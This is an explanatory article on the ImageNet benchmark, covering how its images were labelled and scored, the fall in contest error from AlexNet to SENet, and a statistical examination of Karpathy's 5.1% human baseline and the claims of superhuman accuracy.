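# ImageNet and superhuman image classification: what the benchmark's success did and did not show

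## Object recognition, the ImageNet dataset and how answers are scored

ImageNet is a database of about 14 million labelled photographs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her group built in the late 2000s. From 2010 to 2017 a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, used part of the database to compare programs that name the object in a picture. Each program chose from a fixed list of 1,000 categories, including German shepherds, strawberries and desks. The contest became the main measure of progress in computer vision, the study of how computers can get information from images. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to about 2% in 2017, and in 2015 researchers reported a program that made fewer errors than a person had made on the same task.

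In research papers, "ImageNet" on its own usually means the contest's photographs, also known as ImageNet-1k. It means the same below, except where the text specifies the full database.

### Why naming objects is hard

A program receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel, and has to turn them into a word. This is hard because the numbers can change almost completely while the object stays the same. Turning a mug can hide its handle, moving the lamp can darken its bright side, and a book standing in front of it can cover half of its pixels. Objects in the same class also vary. An office chair and a deckchair are both chairs, but they have little in common as patterns of light. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, took this variation to be the core of the problem. Any one object can cast infinitely many different images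 on the retina, and a recogniser has to give them all the same name.

People recognise objects without effort, so it is easy to underestimate how hard the task is. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set out a plan for summer workers at MIT, who would first write programs to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". The final goal was to name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones. For July, Papert asked only for balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background. For August he wanted cigarette packs and batteries, then tools and cups. This was more careful than the story computer scientists like to tell, in which MIT gave its students the whole of vision as a summer job. Papert wrote only of "a significant part of a visual system". *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a university mailing list, reports at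 second hand that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, also told a class that the group had never been so naive. Still, Papert had planned to reach cups in August, and forty years later the best programs remained well below people at naming everyday things in photographs.

By then the field had shared sets of photographs to test on. In 2003, Li and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology had put together Caltech 101, with 9,146 images in 101 categories such as faces, watches, ants and pianos, plus a category of background clutter. Random guessing would get less than 1% of these right. By 2006 several systems were getting more than 60%, which looked like real progress.

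Pinto and colleagues doubted this and tested it with a model that no neuroscientist would expect to recognise objects. The model was a bank of 96 filters that respond to edges at various orientations and scales, roughly as cells do in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. It had no mechanism for handling changes in an object's position, size or pose. On Caltech 101 it scored 61% after 15 training images per category and 67% after 30, as good as or better than the leading systems it was compared with. They then gave the same model what should have been a far easier task, telling computer-drawn cars from computer-drawn planes, and gradually increased the variation in the objects' position, size and pose. Its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, and training on fifteen times as many images hardly helped.

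A program could therefore do well on Caltech 101 without being able to do what makes recognition hard. Pinto and colleagues suspected that the photographs made this possible, because a person had framed most of them with the object well placed, and the backgrounds were correlated with the categories. The experiment does not show which of these regularities the model exploited, but the main conclusion does not depend on that. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reported that on a later image set with strong variation, the V1-like model again stayed near chance, while three deep neural networks did far better.

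The other main benchmark was PASCAL VOC, a yearly European contest that began in 2005. It had only 20 classes (19,737 images in 2010), but entrants had to find objects in cluttered scenes, a task known as detection, as well as name them. Pinto and colleagues thought detection was so hard that no model could do well on it. If they were right, the results were little help in judging which approach was the most promising.

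### How the photographs got their labels

Li thought the field had put too much work into models and too little into data. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) described how her group collected the data. The group took its categories from WordNet, an electronic dictionary in which each entry is a set of synonyms for one concept and sits below a more general concept. Husky, for example, is below working dog, which is below dog. WordNet has around 80,000 noun entries, and the group hoped to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 photographs each.

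To find candidate images, ImageNet's creators searched for each category's synonyms on several image search engines. Because each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, they also added words from the parent entry (for "whippet", they tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected an average of more than 10,000 candidates per category, but only about one search result in ten showed the intended category.

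People therefore had to check every candidate image. Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) recalled in *Where have we been?*, a talk for the end of the contest, that the group first tried undergraduates. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each and three checks per image, one person working nonstop at two images a second would have needed about 19 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, made the project feasible. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010.

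Each worker saw a batch of candidate pictures with the definition of one category and marked those that contained such an object. Workers were to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Since workers make mistakes and disagree, Deng and colleagues collected several votes per picture, with the number depending on the category. For each category, they first had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures, then used those votes to estimate how likely a picture with a given tally was to show the object. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes.

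Independent checkers reviewed a sample of the categories and found that 99.7% of the labels were correct. For the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports a hand check of 1,500 test images that found five errors, which is also 99.7% correct. The workers answered yes or no to a name they were given, so a yes to "desk" means only that the picture contains a desk. It doesn't show whether the picture also contains a keyboard, or whether anyone would have said "desk" unprompted. This missing information caused trouble once the best programs made few errors of other kinds.

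### From the database to the contest

By August 2014 the full database held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 WordNet entries, well short of the 50 million images that Deng and colleagues had hoped for. The contest used 1,000 of the entries as its classes. The organisers picked them so that no class was a subcategory of another in WordNet, which meant that "dog" and "husky" could not both be on the list. They chose the first list at random and removed obscure entries by hand. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, and did not change the list after that. Many photographs can be classified by anyone who can tell a strawberry from a ship, but others require knowledge that most people lack, such as the difference between two kinds of corgi.

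Since 2012 the contest set has had 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), from which a program learns. It also has 50,000 validation images (50 per class) for checking how well the program has learned, and 100,000 test images (100 per class) for the contest itself. The organisers kept the test labels secret and scored entries on their own server. The validation labels are public, so most later studies report accuracy on the validation images.

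The test images had never been part of the published database, but the organisers gathered them in the same way as the training images, by web search and crowd votes, and then split the collection at random between validation and test. Doing well on them therefore showed that a program could handle new photographs of the kind it had learned from. Objects also tend to appear large in ImageNet photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object fills 35.8% of the picture for the average ImageNet class, against 24.1% in PASCAL VOC. ImageNet's longer list of classes accounts for some of this difference, and its 537 classes with the smallest objects match the PASCAL figure.

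### Three ways to score an answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. It gives every class a degree of confidence, so its answer is a ranking of the classes, which can be marked right or wrong in more than one way.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first guess matches the dataset's label. The organisers immediately saw a problem with this measure. With over a million images, they could label only one kind of object in each. If a photograph shows a strawberry and an apple and the label is "strawberry", a classifier cannot know which of the two to name.

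They therefore let each program give five guesses and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched. Top-5 error is the share of images for which none does. In symbols, let C be the label of an image and c₁ to c₅ the five guesses. Let d be 0 for a guess that equals C and 1 for any other guess. The error on the image is the smallest of the five values of d, and the error of the program is the average of this over all N test images:

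error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

Someone who guessed blindly would score 0.1% in top-1 accuracy and have a top-5 error of 99.5%.

In the early years the organisers also computed a third measure, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used top-5 error alone. The matching rankings are a good reason to use one measure for picking a winner, but a weaker reason to rely on it for judging how good the winner is in absolute terms or compared with a person, because the error rate itself matters there as well as the ranking.

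Researchers later went back over the images and recorded every label that a careful reviewer would accept for each one. Multi-label accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's top prediction is one of these labels.

The table scores four possible answers for a hypothetical photograph labeled "desk" that also shows a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. In this example, reviewers accept the names of all four objects.

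| The classifier's five guesses, in order | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| desk, screen, keyboard, mouse, printer | right | right | right |
| screen, keyboard, mouse, desk, printer | wrong | right | right |
| screen, keyboard, mouse, printer, laptop | wrong | wrong | right |
| dining table, desk, screen, keyboard, mouse | wrong | right | wrong |

In the third row, the classifier named three things that are plainly in the picture, but the contest would still have counted an error. Its best guess in the fourth row is a dining table, which isn't there, yet the contest would have counted a success. Allowing five guesses was meant to make up for missing labels, but it also helps a program that is merely unsure. A program that cannot tell five similar terriers apart may list all five and be counted right. A score of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure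 was used.

### What the score was for

ImageNet's creators described its purpose fairly modestly. Deng and colleagues hoped it would serve as training material, especially for rare objects that earlier collections left out, and as a harder benchmark. They also thought it might help with modelling how concepts relate and with research on human vision. They mentioned "total scene understanding" once, as something to move towards. Russakovsky and colleagues gave the goal of the contest as "to estimate the content of photographs for the purpose of retrieval and automatic annotation", that is, finding pictures by search and tagging them. A program does that job well if its tags are good. When the contest ended, Fei-Fei and Deng counted breakthroughs in object recognition among the results they had expected, and they placed "human-level understanding" of pictures in the future.

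Others began to treat the score as a measure of how well machines can see. The organisers contributed to this by comparing the best programs with a human in the 2014 paper. But a claim about seeing is much broader than the claim about tagging, and the same percentage does not necessarily support both.

In psychological testing, a test has construct validity if its score measures the ability that people take it to measure. An arithmetic test written in difficult English may lack it, because a low mark can come from poor reading. Caltech 101 had the opposite problem, since the edge filters of Pinto and colleagues scored highly without being able to recognise objects. ImageNet was a hundred times larger and far more varied, which rules out some of the easy ways to score highly, though not necessarily all of them. The organisers knew this, and in 2011 they added a second task, in which a program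 had to draw a box around the object it named, to test whether programs had learned what the object looks like "rather than its image context". A program that labels an image "boat" whenever it contains open water will often be right, and its classification score alone would not show that it was relying on the water.

If a program puts the expected label among its five guesses for 98 in 100 of the contest's test images, we can't tell from that score alone what it has learned. It may have learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object wherever they turn up, in which case it should do about as well on fresh photographs, including ones of a chair on its side or a boat in a car park. Or it may have learned what such objects and their surroundings tend to look like in pictures that people put on the web and that strangers then approved by vote.

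## The 2012 contest and the fall in error from 2010 to 2017

For the leading programs in the first two contests, engineers decided in advance what to measure in a picture, and the program learned from labelled photographs only the last step, how to choose among the 1,000 classes. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a program that learned every step, and it made about ten fewer errors per hundred pictures than its nearest rival.

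### Hand-designed features

A typical program from 2010 or 2011 began by describing thousands of small patches of the photograph. The most popular description, SIFT, measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each of 16 parts of a patch, which gives 128 numbers. These numbers stay nearly the same when the light changes or the object moves a little.

The program then pooled the descriptions into one fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector. The simplest way is to keep a vocabulary of typical patches and count how often each turns up. Many strong entries used a richer summary, the Fisher vector, which also records how a picture's patches deviate from the typical ones. A linear classifier then scored each class by multiplying every number in the vector by a weight for that class and adding the results. Training meant finding weights that gave the right class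 a high score.

Russakovsky and colleagues report that a team led by NEC Labs America won in 2010 with a system of this kind, at 28.2% top-5 error. Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with Fisher vectors, at 25.8%. The design was limited because pooling discards most of the information about where the patches were, and a linear classifier cannot recover details that the patch descriptions left out. Improving such a program's ability to tell terriers apart might require inventing a new measurement.

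### AlexNet, step by step

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the Toronto program, now known as AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It is a convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across the whole image, in successive layers. The researchers behind such networks thought that a program should learn its features, and that complex features should build on simpler ones (*Dive into Deep Learning*, chapter on *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*).

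A filter is a small grid of weights. The program lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the results. A simplified three-by-three filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. In a greyscale image where 0 is black and 1 is white, a patch that is dark on the left (0.1) and bright on the right (0.9) gives 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. An evenly grey patch gives 0, and a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives −2.4. The filter therefore picks out vertical edges where the image changes from dark on the left to bright on the right.

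AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so computing one response takes 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 multiplications. Each filter moves four pixels at a time across an image 227 pixels wide, which gives (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across and 55 down. (The paper gives the width as 224, but the arithmetic works only with 227.) The filters produce 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 responses. Each filter uses the same weights in every position, so the layer has only 96 × (363 + 1) = 34,944 numbers to learn, including one added constant per filter. If every response had its own weight for every pixel value in the image, the layer would need about 45 billion. Sharing weights also lets a filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner of the image detect it anywhere.

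After the filters come two simpler operations:

- A rectified unit replaces every negative response with zero, so the −2.4 above becomes 0. Without a step of this sort, a stack of layers could do no more than a single weighted sum. This version also trains faster than the smooth curves that earlier networks used.
- Pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, so that a slight shift of the object changes little. AlexNet pools after some of its filter layers, but not all.

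Four more layers of filters follow, each applied to the output of the previous layer, so later filters can respond to combinations of edges and then to combinations of those combinations. The final three layers connect every unit to every unit in the previous layer, and the last produces 1,000 scores. The network has eight layers and 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

The learned filters in the first layer looked much like some traditional hand-designed ones. This layer also resembled the edge-filter model that Pinto and colleagues had used to show the weakness of Caltech 101 as a benchmark, but their model had no further layers of filters on top.

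A network with 60 million parameters could memorise 1.2 million photographs. To reduce this risk, the team varied the training images and used a method called dropout. They shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random squares of 224 by 224 cut from it, and on their mirror images, which gave about 2,000 versions of each photograph. They also varied the colours slightly. Dropout switches off half the units in the large final layers at random at each training step, so that no unit depends on particular other units.

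Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, on two graphics processors, which are chips built for video games. The network was too large for one chip's three gigabytes of memory, so the team split it across both. Going through the training images 90 times took five to six days.

### Why AlexNet has two scores

Accounts of the 2012 contest give AlexNet's top-5 error as either 16.4% or 15.3%, and both figures are correct. The 16.4% entry averaged the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's images. The 15.3% entry added two networks first trained on the full ImageNet database as it stood in autumn 2011. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features and no extra data, had an error of 26.2%. The fair margin is therefore 9.8 points, and the margin of almost 11 points that some accounts quote includes the benefit of the extra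 data.

The improvement also held on the 2010 data. The organisers had released that year's test labels, so Krizhevsky and colleagues could train and test a network on its images. Their abstract gives a top-5 error of 18.9%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner, and the full paper gives a slightly lower error for the network.

*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, measured this jump in years of earlier progress. The winning error had fallen by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and another fall of that size would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error was 7 points below that, or about three years ahead. Halving a small error is usually harder than cutting a point from a large one, so AI Impacts also measured the jump using the logarithm of the error and its reciprocal, which gave four and six years respectively. All three estimates extend a trend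 from only two contests, so they are rough at best. They do suggest that the older methods might have needed a few more years to match AlexNet, if they could have matched it at all. The runner-up's error in 2012 was no lower than the winning error of 2011.

### From 2013 to 2017

Other teams quickly switched to convolutional networks. The 2013 contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and the vast majority used them. The Visual Geometry Group at Oxford had an error of 27.0% in 2012 with hand-designed features. Its error fell to 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014 with convolutional networks.

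The table lists the winning entries. The errors up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and are for entries that used only the training images provided. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the 2015 figure, and *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 and 2017 figures. The final column shows the fall in error as a share of the previous year's error.

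| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 25% |

The organisers changed some of the classes in 2011 and 2012, so the first three rows are only roughly comparable. The largest drop in percentage points came in 2012, but the error rate fell by a larger proportion in both 2014 and 2015.

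By 2014 the best networks had around twenty layers, and adding more did not help. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks with 18 and 34 layers, and the deeper one had a slightly higher top-1 error, 28.5% against 27.9%. Its error on the training images was also higher, so memorisation could not be the cause. A 34-layer network can always match an 18-layer one by copying its layers and letting the other 16 pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find a solution that good.

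Their remedy was the residual connection, which carries the input x of a small group of layers around the group and adds it to the output:

y = F(x) + x

The layers now only have to learn F(x), the change they make to their input. If the input needs no change, training can push F towards zero, which seems easier than learning to copy the input. These connections reduced the 34-layer network's top-1 error to 25.0% but left the 18-layer network's at 27.9%. He and colleagues then built networks with up to 152 layers, and a combination of six networks won the 2015 contest.

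SENet changed how a network uses its filters by letting the content of the whole picture strengthen some and weaken others. Each filter produces a channel, a map of where its pattern occurs in the picture. A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel over the whole picture, and a very small network within the block turns these averages into a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel. The block then multiplies each channel by its weight. In a 50-layer residual network, the blocks added only 0.26% more calculation.

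The 2017 contest was the last. Judging by the scores, there was little left to measure, which would have been reason enough to stop. The winner missed 2,251 of the 100,000 test photographs, an error rate less than half the 5.1% that the organisers had measured for a trained person. If the organisers' hand check of the labels was representative, about 300 of the labels were themselves wrong.

### Where the gain came from

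All entrants could use the same training images, and the number of images hardly changed from year to year, so more data cannot explain why the winning error kept falling. Extra images also reduced error only modestly. Adding the full database, which is about eleven times the size of the contest set, lowered AlexNet's error from 16.4% to 15.3%, and part of that drop may have come from averaging seven networks instead of five. In 2013, outside data lowered Clarifai's error from 11.7% to 11.2%.

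Data was a precondition for AlexNet's success. Its design is essentially a much larger version of a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. For the next two decades, neural networks did no better than other methods. Researchers probably could not have trained AlexNet's 60 million parameters on a collection as small as Caltech 101.

Computing power was another precondition. In 2011 a different group found that a convolutional network ran 60 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary processor. At that ratio, AlexNet's six days of training would have taken about a year on an ordinary one. In later contests, a lower error did not always require more calculation per image. The 152-layer residual network needs 11.3 billion operations per image, while Oxford's 19-layer network of 2014 needs 19.6 billion.

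The clearest evidence that architecture, the arrangement of a network's layers, reduced error comes from an experiment with two 34-layer networks, one plain and one residual. They had the same number of parameters and the same training, but the residual network's error was 3.5 points lower. Most contest results do not isolate the effect of architecture, because a new winner usually differed from the previous one in its training as well. The winners also averaged the predictions of several networks, which lowered error by about a point for both GoogLeNet (from 7.9% to 6.7%) and ResNet (from 4.5% to 3.6%), although the single-network figures come from the validation images.

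In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) tested how much accuracy depends on training by looking for the best way to train the 50-layer residual network of 2015 without changing its architecture. Their recipe blends two photographs into one and trains the network to identify both objects, uses a newer method of adjusting the weights, and goes through the training images 600 times instead of 90. Top-1 accuracy rose from 75.3% to 80.4%. The 152-layer version scored 78.3% with an older recipe, so better training improved the 50-layer network's accuracy more than tripling its depth would have.

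Part of this gain comes from computing power, since 600 passes take far more computation than 90. But a short version of the recipe, with 100 passes over smaller pictures, still reached 78.1%, so more than half of the improvement did not require longer training.

The same experiments cast some doubt on comparisons between architectures. With older training recipes, the 50-layer network with squeeze-and-excitation blocks had scored 76.7%, against 76.1% for the same network without them. Wightman and colleagues trained both with three new recipes, and the version with the blocks scored lower in two of the three (80.0% against 80.4%, and 77.0% against 78.1%) and slightly higher in the third. This shows that a lead of half a point may be due to the recipe as much as to the design. It does not show that the blocks are useless, because the recipes were tuned for the plain residual network, which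 puts the other one at a disadvantage. In another pair of networks, each scored higher than the other when both were trained with the recipe that suited it.

The large dataset and graphics processors made a network of AlexNet's size possible around 2012, and better architectures and training account for most of the later fall in error. The contributions of architecture and training probably can't be separated exactly, because the benefit of each depends on the other.

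### What the average hid in 2014

The 6.7% error is an average over 1,000 classes, and accuracy varied widely between them. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best accuracy that any entry had achieved on each class from 2012 to 2014, including entries that used extra training data. This measure overstates what any single program could do, since none did so well on every class. The average was 94.6%, and 121 classes, including red fox and stingray, reached 100%. The hardest class reached 59.0%. Hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants were among the hardest, even with five guesses allowed.

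Accuracy was 97.0% for natural objects and 92.8% for man-made ones, so the error rate for man-made objects was more than twice as high. Accuracy was 90.5% for objects without surface texture, such as a punching bag, and 94.6% for objects with a little texture, such as a horse. Russakovsky and colleagues had first matched the groups for how much of the picture the objects fill, so size in the photograph does not explain these gaps. The texture gap also remained when they looked at natural and man-made objects separately. A program for sorting wildlife photographs would therefore have had a lower error rate than the headline figure, and one for finding tools in a workshop probably a higher one.

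Progress was also much slower in the task that required a box around the object as well as its name. The organisers' own comparison has the localisation error falling from 33.5% in 2012 to 25.3% in 2014, about a quarter, while the classification error fell by 59%. (The 33.5% belongs to AlexNet's entry with extra data. With only the provided images it had 34.2%.)

Even the improvement in localisation may owe little to better placement of the boxes. An answer in the localisation task fails if either the name or the box is wrong. Subtracting AlexNet's classification error from its localisation error leaves 17.8 points, a rough measure of how often it named the object correctly but misplaced the box. For Oxford's network, which won the localisation task in 2014, the figure is 18.0 points. The comparison is crude, because teams could submit different entries for the two tasks, and the objects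 that only the later networks could name may also have been harder to box. Still, on these figures, nearly all the progress came from better naming.

Classification accuracy was 96.4% for very large objects such as mosques, boathouses and steel arch bridges, but localisation accuracy was only 73.4%. A program could therefore often name an object correctly without being able to mark where it was. For objects one size smaller, such as lions and schooners, the figures were 97.0% and 82.4%. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that the largest objects tend to appear against distinctive backgrounds, which help a program to name them but not to find them. The figures do not prove that the programs relied on the background, because the edges of a mosque or a bridge may also be harder to draw a box around.

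## The human error rate of 5.1% and the claim of superhuman accuracy

The human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, a researcher in the Stanford laboratory that ran the contest. In late August 2014 he saw that GoogLeNet, that year's winner, had a top-5 error of 6.7%, and he set out to measure a human baseline for comparison, meaning the accuracy of people doing the benchmark task. Russakovsky and colleagues published the results, and Karpathy (2014) described how he got them in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*.

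A person can get some of the answers wrong even though people made the labels, because the two tasks differ. The workers only had to say yes or no to a name such as "Border terrier", while someone who takes the contest's test has to find that name among 1,000 classes.

### How one researcher became the baseline

Karpathy built a web page that showed a test photograph next to the list of classes, each with its name and 13 example photographs from the training set. Similar classes, such as all the motor vehicles, were grouped together. The labeller could scroll through the list or search it by text, and then clicked on five classes.

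Karpathy thought of asking Mechanical Turk workers to label the images, then of paying undergraduates, before organising a labelling party for his colleagues. Even people who had worked on the contest for some time found the task very hard. He tried using GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 classes, but people kept overlooking the right class, and their error rates went as high as 13–15%. He decided that the most efficient way to get close to GoogLeNet's accuracy was to train himself.

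In the contest paper he is annotator A1. He practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, or some 25 hours of work. Many pictures took him very little time, but a dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes. By his own account he enjoyed only the first 200 or so. A second volunteer, A2, practised on 100 images and labelled 258. The table gives their results, with the number of errors in brackets. (Two of A1's counts follow by subtraction from the published totals.)

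| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% (76) | 12.0% (31) |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same images | 6.8% (102) | 5.8% (15) |
| Only the person was right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet was right | 46 | 24 |
| Both were wrong | 30 | 7 |

The figure of 5.1% first appeared as evidence that a person could still beat the best program. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that if A1 and GoogLeNet had been equally accurate, the probability of A1 having a lead of this size would have been 0.022. Their calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of images. Because A1 and GoogLeNet labelled the same images, it is more informative to look only at the 118 that one got right and the other got wrong. A1 got 72 of these right and GoogLeNet got 46. If they had been equally accurate, A1 would have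 got 72 or more right only about 1% of the time, so its lead was probably real.

By the same reasoning, GoogLeNet was better than A2, who was right on only 8 of the 32 images that just one of them classified correctly. Nearly half of A2's errors occurred because A2 didn't consider the right class. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that a person needs a lot of practice to do well on this test. A1 had five times as much practice as A2 and less than half the error rate, though with only two people, talent or patience may explain part of the difference.

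The two annotators also tended to make different mistakes. Of the 204 images that both labelled, A1 alone was right on 19 and A2 alone on 6. Both were wrong on only 5, and the organisers thought the official label was wrong on 2 of those. If an image counts as correct when either annotator got it right, the error falls to 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images. That comparison favours the humans, because two annotators with five guesses each can name up to ten classes. Still, the result suggests that a group who discussed their answers could have done better than 5.1%.

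### Dog breeds and sunglasses

Karpathy and his colleagues sorted A1's and GoogLeNet's errors on the 1,500 images by likely cause. The numbers are their estimates.

| Likely cause | A1 (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Unaware that the class was on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few example photographs | 4 | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
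| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changed colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other depiction | 0 | 6 |

About five images had wrong labels, which caused roughly the same number of errors for people and for the model. The remaining errors had rarer causes, such as extreme close-ups, rotated pictures and collages, all of which people handled better than the model did. People could also use writing in the picture, such as the words "face powder" on an otherwise featureless container.

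GoogLeNet had trouble with small objects, such as a standing person's sunglasses or an ant on the stem of a flower, even when there was nothing else in the picture to name. A person can work out what such an object is from its surroundings. For example, a few barely visible feathers next to someone's hand are probably a quill, since people hold quills. But GoogLeNet was much better at telling apart animals that most people could identify only as a dog, a snake or a monkey.

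Twenty-two of A1's errors came from not knowing the class list or from relying on the example photographs. In 18 cases he did not know that the right class existed, and the label was usually obvious once someone pointed it out. In the other four, the 13 example photographs misled him. A labeller might rule out "Kelpie" for a brown dog, for instance, if every Kelpie in the examples had a black coat. GoogLeNet could not make the first kind of error, because it computes a score for every class, and it had learned from hundreds of photographs per class rather than 13. Without these 22 errors, A1's error rate would have been 3.6%. A labeller who knew animals better might have avoided another 28. The 5.1% figure therefore reflects how well Karpathy had learned an unfamiliar list in his practice sessions as well as how well he could see what was in the pictures.

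### The Microsoft result of February 2015

He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research in Beijing reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on all 100,000 test images in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). The paper's subtitle was "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification", and they believed they were the first to do this.

The team made two changes to the usual network. The first replaced the rectified unit with one that multiplies negative responses by a number a instead of setting them to zero:

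f(y) = y if y is above 0, and a × y otherwise

Training adjusts the parameter *a* along with the weights, and each channel can have its own value. When *a* = 0, the unit is an ordinary rectified unit. Replacing ordinary rectified units with these in a 14-layer network lowered top-1 error from 33.8% to 32.6% and added almost no computation.

The second change was to the random weights that training starts with. If they are slightly too small, the signal shrinks at every layer and can nearly vanish in a deep network. An earlier rule set the weights' standard deviation to √(1/n), where n is the number of inputs that each filter adds up. That rule ignored rectified units, which set about half of the responses to zero. He and colleagues showed that √(2/n) keeps the signal at a steady size. The two rules differ by a factor of only √2 per layer, but over 30 layers this compounds to about 33,000.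 A 30-layer network learned with the new rule but did not learn at all with the old one.

However, the 30-layer network was less accurate than the 14-layer one. Kaiming He's team found a way to benefit from greater depth only later that year, with the residual connections of ResNet. For the February result, they used networks of 19 and 22 layers, made one of them wider, and combined six networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images, so the team got below the human rate of 5.1% only by combining networks.

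He and colleagues wrote that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". Their program still made mistakes that people would easily avoid, especially where the answer depended on context. It made no errors in 113 classes, but it missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. They added that on everyday categories, such as those in PASCAL VOC, machines still failed in cases that are trivial for humans.

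Microsoft repeated this caveat when it announced the result. In the announcement, *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, Eckel quoted Jian Sun, who explained the team's result with an example for the coming Year of the Sheep. Sun said that people have no trouble telling a sheep from a cow and computers are not perfect at it, but that computers are better at telling one breed of sheep from another. This fits the 2014 error counts quite well.

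Later accounts often wrongly say that ResNet was the first program to beat the human error rate of 5.1%, and that the first program to do so had an error of 4.5%. ResNet won the 2015 contest with 3.57%, but He and colleagues had published their 4.94% about ten months before they described ResNet. Karpathy noted on 14 February 2015 that several teams had already reported results better than his. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) makes both mistakes. It dates the crossing by a figure of 4.5% for "He et al", and its footnote cites the ResNet paper, where 4.49% is the error of a single 152-layer network on the validation images. The two papers are easy to confuse because they have the same four authors and the same year, and 4.49 looks a lot like 4.94.

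### A difference of two photographs

Had Karpathy labelled a different 1,500 images, his error rate would have come out a little higher or lower by luck. The standard error measures how much. For an error rate p on n images it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.051 × 0.949/1,500) ≈ 0.0057

or 0.57 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a sample's rate falls within two standard errors of the rate on all images, so Karpathy's true rate probably lay between about 4.0% and 6.2%. The program's rate is far more precise, with a standard error of 0.07 points, because it comes from 100,000 images.

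The difference between 5.1% and 4.94% is less than a third of Karpathy's standard error. At a rate of 4.94%, the program would make about 74 errors in 1,500 images, and Karpathy made 76. About five of the 1,500 images had wrong labels, which is more than the two-error difference. The Microsoft team reported its result correctly, but a difference this small would be expected even if the program and Karpathy were equally accurate, so it does not show that the program was better.

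ResNet's top-5 error of 3.57% was 1.5 points lower than Karpathy's 5.1%. ResNet's rate corresponds to about 54 errors in 1,500 images, and the gap is roughly 2.6 standard errors. If Karpathy's true rate had been the same as ResNet's, a gap that large would have occurred by chance about once in a hundred tries. So by the end of 2015 there was good evidence that a program had a lower top-5 error than Karpathy.

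This calculation accounts for chance in the choice of photographs but not for the choice of person, which matters much more. A1 and A2 differed by almost 7 points, about twelve times A1's standard error. Karpathy wrote in his February 2015 note, "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." More effort and expertise bring fewer errors. His own error rate was 5.1%, and he put that of his colleagues, who had little training and less patience, at up to 15%. From the types of errors he made, he estimated that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, and that about 2% was an optimistic limit.

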